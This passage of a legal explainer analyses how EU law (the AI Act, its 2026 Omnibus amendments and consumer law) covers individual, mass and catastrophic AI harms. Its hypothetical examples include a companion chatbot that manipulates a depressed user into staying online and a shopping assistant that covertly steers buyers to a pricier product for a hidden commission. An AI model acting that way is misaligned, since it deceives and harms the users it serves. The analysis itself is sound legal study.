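# How far EU AI and consumer law covers systemic and catastrophic AI risks

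## Which EU laws apply to the AI people use, and what counts as a large-scale risk?

Four bodies of European Union (EU) law apply to the artificial intelligence (AI) that people in the EU use: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, consumer law and product liability law. All four deal with everyday harm, such as a misleading answer from a chatbot or a faulty device that injures its owner. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act also impose duties concerning harm to society as a whole. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced AI models to assess and reduce risks such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. How far the four laws cover these larger risks depends on what each law requires, who enforces it and who can invoke it.

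The EU was unusual in making its AI rules binding. When it adopted the AI Act in 2024, regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observed in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

### What each law protects, and when it acts

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, protects health, safety and fundamental rights, mainly by setting conditions for putting AI on the market to prevent harm before it occurs. Article 1, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the official consolidated text, counts democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among those rights, so the Act's stated purpose goes beyond protecting individual users.

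The Digital Services Act protects people online against illegal content and society-wide harm. It also acts largely before harm occurs, because the biggest platforms and search engines must assess their risks in advance. Consumer law protects people who buy or use products and services for private purposes against misleading selling, unfair contract terms and unsafe products. Its prohibitions apply from the first day of sale, but authorities and consumers tend to invoke them after a bad practice has begun. Product liability law acts after the harm, by compensating people injured by defective products.

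Whether the law acts before or after harm occurs matters more as the harm grows, because damages can compensate for a financial loss but do much less for a city that has lost its water supply.

The four also differ in legal form. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act are regulations. A regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (AI Act, *Article 113*), so the same text applies in Poland and Portugal. Product liability and much of consumer law are instead covered by directives, which set a result and leave each member state to write its own law to achieve it. An injured person therefore sues under national law, such as the Spanish law that implements the directive, and procedure can vary from country to country. Even under a regulation, national authorities have to do the enforcing for many AI systems.

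### Systems and models, providers and deployers

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. ChatGPT is an AI system, and the trained component inside it that does the inferring is a model. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. One model may be part of thousands of systems, so a flaw in it can affect many of them.

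Most duties under the Act fall on a provider or a deployer. The provider develops a system or model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The deployer uses a system in its work. *Scope and objectives*, a set of answers about the Act from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives the example of a bank that uses a CV-screening tool on job applicants. The tool's developer is a provider and the bank is a deployer. The roles can overlap. A company that builds its own AI system becomes a provider even if only its own staff use it, according to a National Law Review guide for executives.

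The Act applies to the job applicant in the Commission's example as an "affected person", not as a provider or deployer. The same is true of someone who chats with an AI at home, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act places almost all its duties on businesses and public bodies. A provider that places a model on the EU market has the same duties whether its headquarters are in France, the US or China.

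### Three scales of harm

"Large-scale" can mean two different things, and conflating them causes much of the confusion about what EU law covers. Separating three scales helps avoid this.

Individual harm is harm to one user. For example, a chatbot tells a man the wrong dose of a medicine, and he takes it and falls ill.

Mass harm is the same harm repeated across many people, as when a chatbot gives the same wrong dose to millions of users. Even a small error rate can cause it. The European Commission notes that a 0.1% error rate in facial recognition can have a significant impact on large populations, for instance at train stations. At that rate, scanning ten million faces produces ten thousand mistakes.

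A catastrophe is harm of extreme scale, such as mass death or the lasting breakdown of vital services. Its victims may never have used the AI product involved, for example if someone else used it to help make a pathogen. The Commission's examples of what powerful models could do include chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, sophisticated large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control.

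A law can work well at one scale of harm and hardly at all at another. When an individual is harmed, there is an identifiable victim, product and company, which is the situation courts know best. With mass harm, each case may look trivial or accidental, and the company may be the only one with the data to see the pattern. In a catastrophe, the victims have no contract with the provider, a criminal may have used the model to cause the deaths, and a remedy that begins with a complaint comes too late.

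None of the three scales is a legal category. Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how far the number of victims counts towards severity. The Act's list of "serious incidents" includes both the death of one person and a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act also defines a "widespread infringement", but the definition depends on how many member states an unlawful practice affects, so the harm in each case may be slight. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both use "systemic risk" as a legal term, but with different meanings, and the AI Act does not define catastrophic risk. The following sections therefore assess each law against all three scales, regardless of the terms it uses.

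### How the AI Act came to have two layers

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021 as a product-safety law. Under such laws, the manufacturer declares a product's purpose and checks the product against the requirements for that purpose before selling it. The proposal likewise sorted AI systems by their intended use, so software for ranking job applicants would face strict requirements and a spam filter would face almost none.

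A general-purpose model fits badly into such a scheme because its developer has no single purpose to declare. The same model can draft a letter, rank applicants or explain how to culture a bacterium. Legislators took up the problem during the negotiations. According to European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the national governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament endorsed its own on 14 June 2023. The Council's text, settled less than a week after ChatGPT appeared, contained provisions on general-purpose AI systems. The Parliament's text went further, with duties for the developers of what it called foundation models. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The Parliament formally approved it in March 2024 and the Council in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August that year.

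The outcome was a second layer on top of the first. The original layer still sorts systems by use, into the four levels of risk that the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out:

- The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and harmful manipulation.
- High-risk uses, such as credit scoring, exam marking and safety components in infrastructure, carry strict requirements.
- Chatbots and deepfakes carry duties of transparency.
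- Everything else, which is most AI, carries next to no new duties.

The added rules depend on what a model can do. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

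The European Commission places the most serious dangers at the model level. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it lists large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, including cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, manipulation of people, threats to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

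Roughly, the AI Act's rules for systems deal with harm to individuals and its rules for models deal with catastrophes, but the two overlap. The list of high-risk systems includes AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, where one failure could hurt a whole city. The model rules also cover threats to fundamental rights, which can affect people one at a time. The division still helps explain why an all-purpose chatbot may face little more than transparency duties as a system, while the model inside it falls under the Act's heaviest duties for models.

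### Article 2(9): the older laws stay in force

Under Article 2(9), the AI Act applies "without prejudice" to other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety, so those rules continue to apply in full. A company cannot defend itself against a consumer claim by showing that it complied with the AI Act. For example, if a shop's chatbot tells customers that they are talking to a machine, as the Act requires, but misleads them about the price, the shop may still have broken consumer law. AI in the lowest risk level, such as a product recommender with no specific duties under the Act, is also subject to the ordinary rules on misleading and unsafe products.

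Recital 9 of the AI Act also confirms that existing rights to compensation for defective products remain unaffected (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles). Article 2(5) leaves unchanged the Digital Services Act's rules on when online intermediaries are liable.

However, Article 2(9) only preserves existing protection. This limit matters for catastrophe because where consumer law gives no rights to a bystander who never bought or used the product, Article 2(9) does not add any.

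The July 2026 amendments did not change Article 2(9), according to the comparison of old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. They changed paragraphs 2 and 7 and added paragraph 13. The new paragraph works in the opposite direction from Article 2(9) by letting the Commission limit the AI Act's own requirements for some AI in regulated products, where the sector's product-safety law protects people at least as well.

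### The AI Omnibus and the timetable

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" or AI Omnibus, made those amendments. The Commission had proposed it on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems would have started to apply.

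The rules were delayed mainly because the preparations needed to apply them were late. Providers of high-risk systems need technical standards to know how to comply in practice, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their August 2025 deadline. In the Omnibus, the European Union also cited member states' slowness in setting up national authorities. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for high-risk AI in regulated products by twelve.

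| Date | What applies from then | Place in the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the duty on AI literacy and the first eight bans | Article 113(a) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, including those about systemic risk | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | All rules without a date of their own, including transparency for chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's power to fine model providers | Article 113, general date |
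| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; duty to mark AI-generated content, for generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Articles 113(a) and 111(4) |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing (Annex III) | Article 113(c)(i) |
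| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | Article 113(c)(ii) |

The date for older models is easy to miss because the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list it. It appears in the consolidated Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The date probably matters most for ageing models that other companies have built into their products, since developers replace their leading models quickly.

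The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements, which deal most directly with harm to individuals, but kept the dates for the model rules, which deal most directly with catastrophic risks. In December 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, can already enforce the duties about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Someone whom an algorithm turns down for a job has to wait another year for the high-risk requirements to apply.

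The National Law Review's message to executives that the underlying obligations have not changed is broadly right for the high-risk requirements, but less so elsewhere. For example, providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding, without having to guarantee a particular level.

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before its date in the table must meet the new requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date may keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Systems for private companies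 have no such deadline, so a hiring tool that reached the market in 2027 and never changed could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

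## What does the AI Act do for a person who uses AI or is judged by it?

The AI Act protects individuals mainly through duties on companies and public bodies. It also gives individuals two rights, to complain to an authority (Article 85) and to have certain decisions explained (Article 86). The duties depend on which of the Act's four tiers an AI system falls into, and there are almost none for systems in the lowest tier.

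### Manipulation and exploited vulnerability

Six of the nine practices that Article 5 bans involve AI systems that judge or identify people, including social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile and reading employees' emotions. The bans are narrower than their names suggest. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* describes some of the limits the Commission set in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025. An employer's software may detect that a worker is smiling but may not infer that he is happy. The ban on reading emotions does not cover systems that detect a professional driver's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion.

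Two other bans protect people from the AI they are using. One is the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). To enforce it, an authority has to show a manipulative technique, distorted behaviour and significant harm.

The technique must be subliminal, meaning that it works below the threshold of awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". It must materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision so much that they make one they would not otherwise have made. This distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. The behaviour must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to the person, someone else or a group. Under recital 29, the harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can build up over time. Because likely harm is enough, an authority can act before anyone gets hurt. An app that nags people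 into ten more minutes of scrolling would probably not meet the test.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a weakness arising from a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The authority must still show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm. The ban protects children and people in extreme poverty, but because the list of weaknesses is closed, it may not protect a healthy adult who is lonely or grieving.

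The hardest word to interpret in the AI Act's manipulation test is probably "purposefully". A company that scripts a chatbot to make users feel guilty for leaving has chosen a manipulative technique. But another developer may have trained its chatbot only to keep conversations going, and the chatbot may have learned to guilt-trip users because it works. Recital 29 makes clear that nobody needs to have intended the harm, but it is less clear whether somebody must have intended the technique. Article 5 uses "purposefully" and "effect" in the same sentence, so a company could rely on the first word and an authority on the second.

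### The ban on "nudification" systems

The ninth ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers AI that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims, according to Euronews (2026). The Commission had not proposed such a ban. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council introduced it in March 2026 while the Parliament was drafting its own version.

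A provider breaks the ban by selling a system whose purpose is to make this material, such as an app that promises to undress anyone in a photo. More importantly, the ban can also cover image generators and chatbots that companies sell for ordinary purposes. The provider of such a system breaks it if two conditions hold:

- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can get without significant technical modification.
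- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

Recital 12 of the AI Omnibus gives examples of safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The final text is less absolute than the duty Euronews described after the provisional deal in May, which was to build "permanent safety blocks" into the core software. If one user tricks a well-protected chatbot into producing a nude image, that alone does not prove a breach, but the provider has to respond once it learns of the trick.

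The ban on using such systems is narrower, applying only to a deployer who uses one to make the prohibited material. Someone who uses AI privately is not a deployer, so a teenager who "undresses" a classmate's photo at home probably does not break the AI Act. But he may well commit a crime under national law, which the Omnibus leaves intact.

Critics doubt that victims will find the ban easy to use. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital-rights advocate cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026), objects that requiring an identifiable person sets a higher threshold for protection. The requirement excludes images of invented adults, but it should be a small obstacle for a victim whose face is in the picture, though it could be a larger one if the picture shows only the body.

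What counts as "reasonable and adequate" will depend partly on the Commission's guidelines, which are still a draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026). The maximum fine for breaking any of the nine bans is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### High-risk uses and their postponed duties

Article 6 makes an AI system high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use.

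Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. AI that controls a safety function in robot-assisted surgery is an example. The Omnibus narrowed this category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is no longer a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

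Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Essential services include credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt its system from the high-risk category if the provider itself concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider documents this assessment and registers the system in an EU database. The exception never covers systems that profile people, so most tools that score individuals stay high-risk.

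Companies have had to classify their systems without much official help. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines and released a draft on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*).

The provider of a high-risk system has the heavier duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Before selling it, the provider must assess whether it meets these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does this itself, without an outside inspector. After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents.

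The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its performance. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, welcomes the Omnibus keeping these assessments. But the Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and EDRi fears that this could become a shortcut. The worry seems fair, because an assessment written to protect personal data may barely cover other harms, such as a benefits system shutting out disabled people.

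These duties are the Act's fullest protection for people judged by an AI system, but the Omnibus has postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest.

### Disclosure, marking and minimal-risk AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 started on schedule, on 2 August 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini described them the next day.

- Providers of chatbots must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
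- Providers of generative AI must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, such as metadata or an invisible watermark.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data must inform the people exposed to them.

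The marking duty requires a mark that software can read, so a visible caption or watermark is not enough, as Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* points out. The Commission has endorsed a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Companies that do not follow it need to be able to explain how their own methods comply.

Article 50 gives people little more than information. Users must be told that they are interacting with a chatbot by the first interaction at the latest, but the Article does not require the provider to repeat the notice, even to someone who has used the chatbot every day for six months. It also does not regulate what the chatbot says. Private individuals who post deepfakes have no duty under the Act to label them, because they are not deployers, although the file should still contain the generator's hidden mark.

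All other AI falls into the lowest tier, minimal risk, which includes spam filters and inventory forecasting, as the National Law Review notes. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but the codes of conduct for this tier are voluntary. Users have to rely on other laws for protection, such as consumer and data protection law.

### Complaining and getting an explanation

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has infringed the Act may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national body that checks products on the market. The complainant need not be a victim, so a consumer group or a worried parent can also complain. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the Article does not entitle the complainant to a decision, a reply by a certain date or compensation. The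 General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives complainants stronger rights here, because they can go to court if a data protection authority does not update them on their complaint within three months.

Article 85 leaves other remedies open. According to The Brussels Times, the Commission has said that people can also go directly to court over violations of the ban on nudification systems. National law would largely determine the procedure and what a claimant could win.

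The AI Office, instead of a national authority, supervises AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. ChatGPT is a likely example. The Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. People submit complaints about these systems through an online form, which the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* explains. They can write in any official EU language but cannot remain anonymous, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

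The form does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model providers' duties, including those on systemic risk. A separate channel accepts such complaints from companies that have built a system on another provider's model. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* and Latvijas Banka describe a third, anonymous channel for whistleblowers with a professional connection to the provider or deployer. A member of the public who believes that a developer has neglected the risk of biological weapons cannot use any of the three for that complaint.

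*Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can then require the deployer to explain clearly the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the final choice.

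*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues that people cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it. That is a good argument for the AI Act's right to an explanation, but an explanation does not reverse the decision. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists exceptions to the right, including AI safety components in critical infrastructure and cases where EU or national law restricts it. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, predicts that the new right will have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains a similar one for automated decisions.

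It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (Sozialministerium, 2025), written before the Omnibus, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. The Omnibus did not change that date, but it postponed Article 6, which makes the uses in Annex III high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that no credit-scoring system is legally "high-risk" before December 2027, so it owes no explanation under Article 86 until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators delayed the other duties because technical standards were missing, while a bank can explain a refusal without those standards. The applicant's reading fits the purpose of the delay better, but the bank's has a firm basis in the text. For now, it seems safer for an applicant to rely on the GDPR.

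### Example: an AI system refuses a loan

Suppose that a bank uses a software company's AI system to score loan applicants, and turns a woman down because of her score.

None of the bans is likely to apply. The ban on social scoring could apply if the system marked people down for behaviour unrelated to repaying debts, but ordinary scoring from financial data is lawful. Such scoring is a high-risk use under point 5(b) of Annex III, and because scoring a person's creditworthiness involves profiling, the software company cannot rely on the exception in Article 6(3). Article 50 is relevant only if the woman applied through a chatbot.

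From December 2027 the software company would have to check its data for bias, and the bank would have to tell her about the system and assign someone competent to oversee it. These duties may not apply if the product was already on the market by then and its design has not changed. In December 2026 a complaint under Article 85 about poor data or missing oversight would probably fail, because the companies would not yet have these duties. The financial supervisor, not the AI Office, would normally handle such a complaint.

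A loan applicant judged by an automated credit score can best rely today on data protection law. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender relies heavily on it. The applicant can then ask for meaningful information about the logic behind the score and for human review of her case. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also provides for human review of automated credit checks, but none of these rights entitles her to the loan.

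Now suppose the system wrongly marks down everyone who has recently moved house. Thousands of people are refused, and each sees only her own refusal. An explanation might mention her address history without revealing that the system misreads it. The data checks the Act requires of the provider are better suited to this kind of mass harm, because the provider can compare all the cases. The Omnibus makes some of these checks easier. Under strict conditions, it lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. This also exposes more sensitive data, and EDRi lists it among the ways the Omnibus weakened safeguards.

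### Example: a companion chatbot deepens a user's distress

A nineteen-year-old with depression talks every night to a companion chatbot, an AI system designed to act as a friend or partner. It agrees with her darkest thoughts, tells her nobody else understands her and pleads with her to stay when she wants to log off. She stops seeing her therapist, and her depression gets worse.

The bans are her main protection, and both might apply. The chatbot's pleading is the most promising basis for applying the manipulation ban, especially if internal documents show that the company designed the pleading to keep users online. The chatbot's agreement with everything she says is harder to describe as "purposefully" manipulative. Giving up therapy is plausibly a decision she would not otherwise have made, and her worsening depression is significant harm. The authority would still have to show that the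 chatbot caused the decision, and her illness might have caused it instead.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not depend on which technique the chatbot used. Long-term depression can count as a disability, and an authority could argue that the chatbot exploited it. But "exploits" suggests more than failing to notice that a user is ill, so the case would be stronger if the chatbot had adapted its behaviour to her condition. A user who was equally distressed after a break-up, but not ill, might fall outside this ban.

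Annex III of the AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, but not companionship. The Act's definition of emotion recognition requires biometric data, so a companion chatbot could be high-risk if it infers sadness from a user's voice, but not if it infers it from typed messages, even if it does so more accurately. A chatbot sold to treat depression might be a medical device and become high-risk through Annex I, but a company can avoid those requirements by marketing it as a friend.

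The remaining duty is to tell her that she is talking to an AI. She knew this from the start and became attached anyway.

She, her parents or a patients' group could complain. The complaint would go to the AI Office if the company built the chatbot on its own general-purpose model, and to a national authority otherwise. Unlike in the loan case, the rules already apply, so the regulator could act now. But it would have to meet one of the Act's most demanding tests, because there are no lesser duties on the design of companion chatbots.

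### Where sorting by use fails against large-scale harm

The tiers cover some large-scale harm. The ban on manipulation extends to groups and to harm suffered by third parties, so it could apply to a system that deceives many people at once or persuades a user to attack someone. Annex III also includes AI intended to influence elections. The clearest protection against disaster is point 2 of Annex III, which covers AI safety components in critical infrastructure.

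In a city's waterworks, an AI system that prevents dangerous pressure in the pipes is a safety component, and from December 2027 its provider must make it robust, secure and open to human oversight. A system that only saves electricity at the pumps is not high-risk, unless its failure would endanger people. A system that only protects the waterworks from hackers is not high-risk either, because recital 55 excludes components with a purely cybersecurity purpose.

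An attacker might instead ask a general assistant to find weaknesses in the waterworks' control software and write code to exploit them. This could also cut off the city's water, but the assistant is not high-risk. The Act classifies a system by its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, and no provider advertises an assistant for sabotage. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, but that duty begins only once the intended purpose has made a system high-risk. For the assistant, the tiers require little more than telling users that they are talking to a machine.

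If the waterworks itself connects the assistant to its valves as a safety control, however, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The assistant's original developer must then help with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the developer's terms of use may be enough to avoid this duty, even though the waterworks may lack the knowledge to fulfil its own duties.

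Sorting AI systems by intended use is defensible, because a developer cannot test an assistant against every possible purpose, and imposing the full high-risk requirements on all general assistants would burden many harmless uses. Legislators also addressed the most dangerous capabilities through separate rules for models. But the ban on nudification systems shows that rules for systems need not depend on intended purpose. It requires safeguards against foreseeable misuse even in a general image generator whose provider never intended it to make such pictures. The Act has no equivalent ban on systems that foreseeably and reproducibly help users write destructive malware or grow a pathogen.

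## What does consumer law add against misleading, manipulative or unsafe AI?

Consumer law applies to an AI product whatever its tier under the AI Act. The Act imposes few duties for general assistants or companion chatbots, but the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive still requires businesses that offer them to consumers to market them honestly, and Directive (EU) 2019/770 on digital content and services requires those businesses to supply what they promised. The General Product Safety Regulation also requires sellers of consumer products to keep dangerous ones off the market. In November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act.

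### The ban on unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) covers how traders promote, sell and supply products, including digital services, to consumers. Annex I lists practices that are always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. An authority can act against these practices without showing any effect on consumers.

Practices outside the list can also be unfair if they are misleading or aggressive. A trader misleads consumers by giving false information, presenting true information deceptively, or leaving out something they need to know, including the trader's commercial motive. Aggressive practices use harassment, coercion or undue influence. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) fined the online shop Deghi €2 million in June for a countdown timer that restarted with the same discounts whenever it ran out. The authority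 called the timer a "dark pattern", a common name for design that manipulates users.

A general ban covers any other practice that falls short of professional diligence and distorts consumers' economic behaviour. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes professional diligence as the skill and care that a trader can reasonably be expected to show, judged by honest market practice or good faith.

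Unless the practice is on the list, an authority must also show that it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have taken. Buying, paying and cancelling are transactional decisions. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) says the Digital Fairness Act would write into law an interpretation that also counts continuing to use a service. On that interpretation, a chatbot that pleads with a user to stay may distort a transactional decision even if the user spends nothing.

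In consumer law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but the EU's Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions. If a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect a vulnerable group, the authority considers the average member of that group instead.

These tests are easier to meet than those in the AI Act's ban on manipulation, because they require neither significant harm nor a "purposeful" technique. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), the Court held that a company had misled a consumer by giving him wrong information, even though the error was unintentional and affected only him. A shop whose chatbot invents a 60-day return period therefore cannot defend itself by arguing that nobody programmed the mistake.

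The directive does not make every false answer unlawful, however. If a chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong, the error has nothing to do with selling a product, unlike what the company tells users about the chatbot's reliability.

### Example: a shopping assistant with a hidden commission

A woman asks a free AI shopping assistant for the cheapest quiet washing machine. Two models meet her needs equally well, one at €480 and one at €620. A retailer pays the assistant's operator an extra commission on sales of the more expensive one. The assistant recommends only that model, calls it the best match and does not mention the commission.

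The directive applies because the operator is a trader, even though the assistant is free, and the assistant's recommendation promotes a product. An authority's quickest route is Annex I, which bans search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking. An increased commission per sale can count as such a payment. The authority would also have to argue that a chatbot's answer is a "search result". That seems reasonable when the user asks for products and the assistant picks from a catalogue, but legislators wrote the rule in 2019 with ranked lists in mind.

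If the argument failed, the authority could rely on the rules against misleading practices. The operator hid its commercial motive, and the claim that the more expensive machine was the best match was false. The authority would still have to show that the average consumer would probably have chosen differently. This is easy when two equally good machines differ in price by €140, but it would be harder if the more expensive one were slightly quieter.

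Suppose instead that nobody told the assistant to favour the more expensive machine, but it learned to do so because the operator trained it to maximise revenue. The result under consumer law is the same, because the operator's intention does not matter. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would probably not apply in either case, since an overpayment of €140 is hardly significant harm.

The practice is hard to detect. If 100,000 people overpay by €140 each, they lose €14 million in total, but each has seen only one plausible recommendation and has no reason to complain. An authority could ask the assistant the same question many times, or demand the operator's contracts with retailers. Once it has found the practice, a single order to stop it protects every later user.

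### The Italian case against DeepSeek

In 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case under these rules against the two Chinese companies that operate the DeepSeek chatbot. According to ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on "Hallucinations"*, the companies allegedly had not warned users clearly enough about hallucinations, meaning inaccurate or invented answers.

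According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, DeepSeek had displayed only a general notice, not in Italian, that users were dealing with an AI system and that its answers were "for reference only". DeepSeek replied that no developer knows how to eliminate hallucinations, and that it was meeting its duty of care by improving its training data and letting the model consult outside sources.

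Because DeepSeek's chatbot was free, the authority also had to identify a decision that the missing warning could distort. According to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, it treated the choice to use a chatbot at all as a commercial decision, even when no money changes hands. On that reasoning, being free does not exempt a chatbot from consumer law.

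The authority closed the case on 16 December 2025 in return for binding commitments. GALA reports that DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, another warning in conversations about legal, medical or financial matters, and an Italian translation of its terms. It also promised technical work to reduce hallucinations. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced that it had closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the operator of the chatbot service NOVA AI.

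None of the three cases ended with a finding of infringement, so they do not establish that a missing warning is unlawful. The commitments bind only the companies that gave them. DeepSeek's technical commitment may be more useful than the warnings, because people soon stop noticing a sentence that is always on the screen.

Two Italian regulators also disagreed in this case about which law applies. The communications regulator declined to give an opinion because it thought DeepSeek's systems could fall under the Digital Services Act, which it enforces. The competition authority rejected this view and added that the Act does not affect consumer law in any case.

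### The right to a service that works as promised

Directive 2019/770 gives consumers a claim against a trader that supplies a faulty digital service. It applies when the consumer pays or provides personal data that the trader uses for more than supplying the service or complying with the law. A free chatbot may therefore qualify if its provider uses people's conversations for advertising or training new models.

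The service must match the contract, be fit for the purposes such services normally serve, and be as capable and secure as consumers can reasonably expect. The trader must supply the updates, including security updates, needed to keep it that way.

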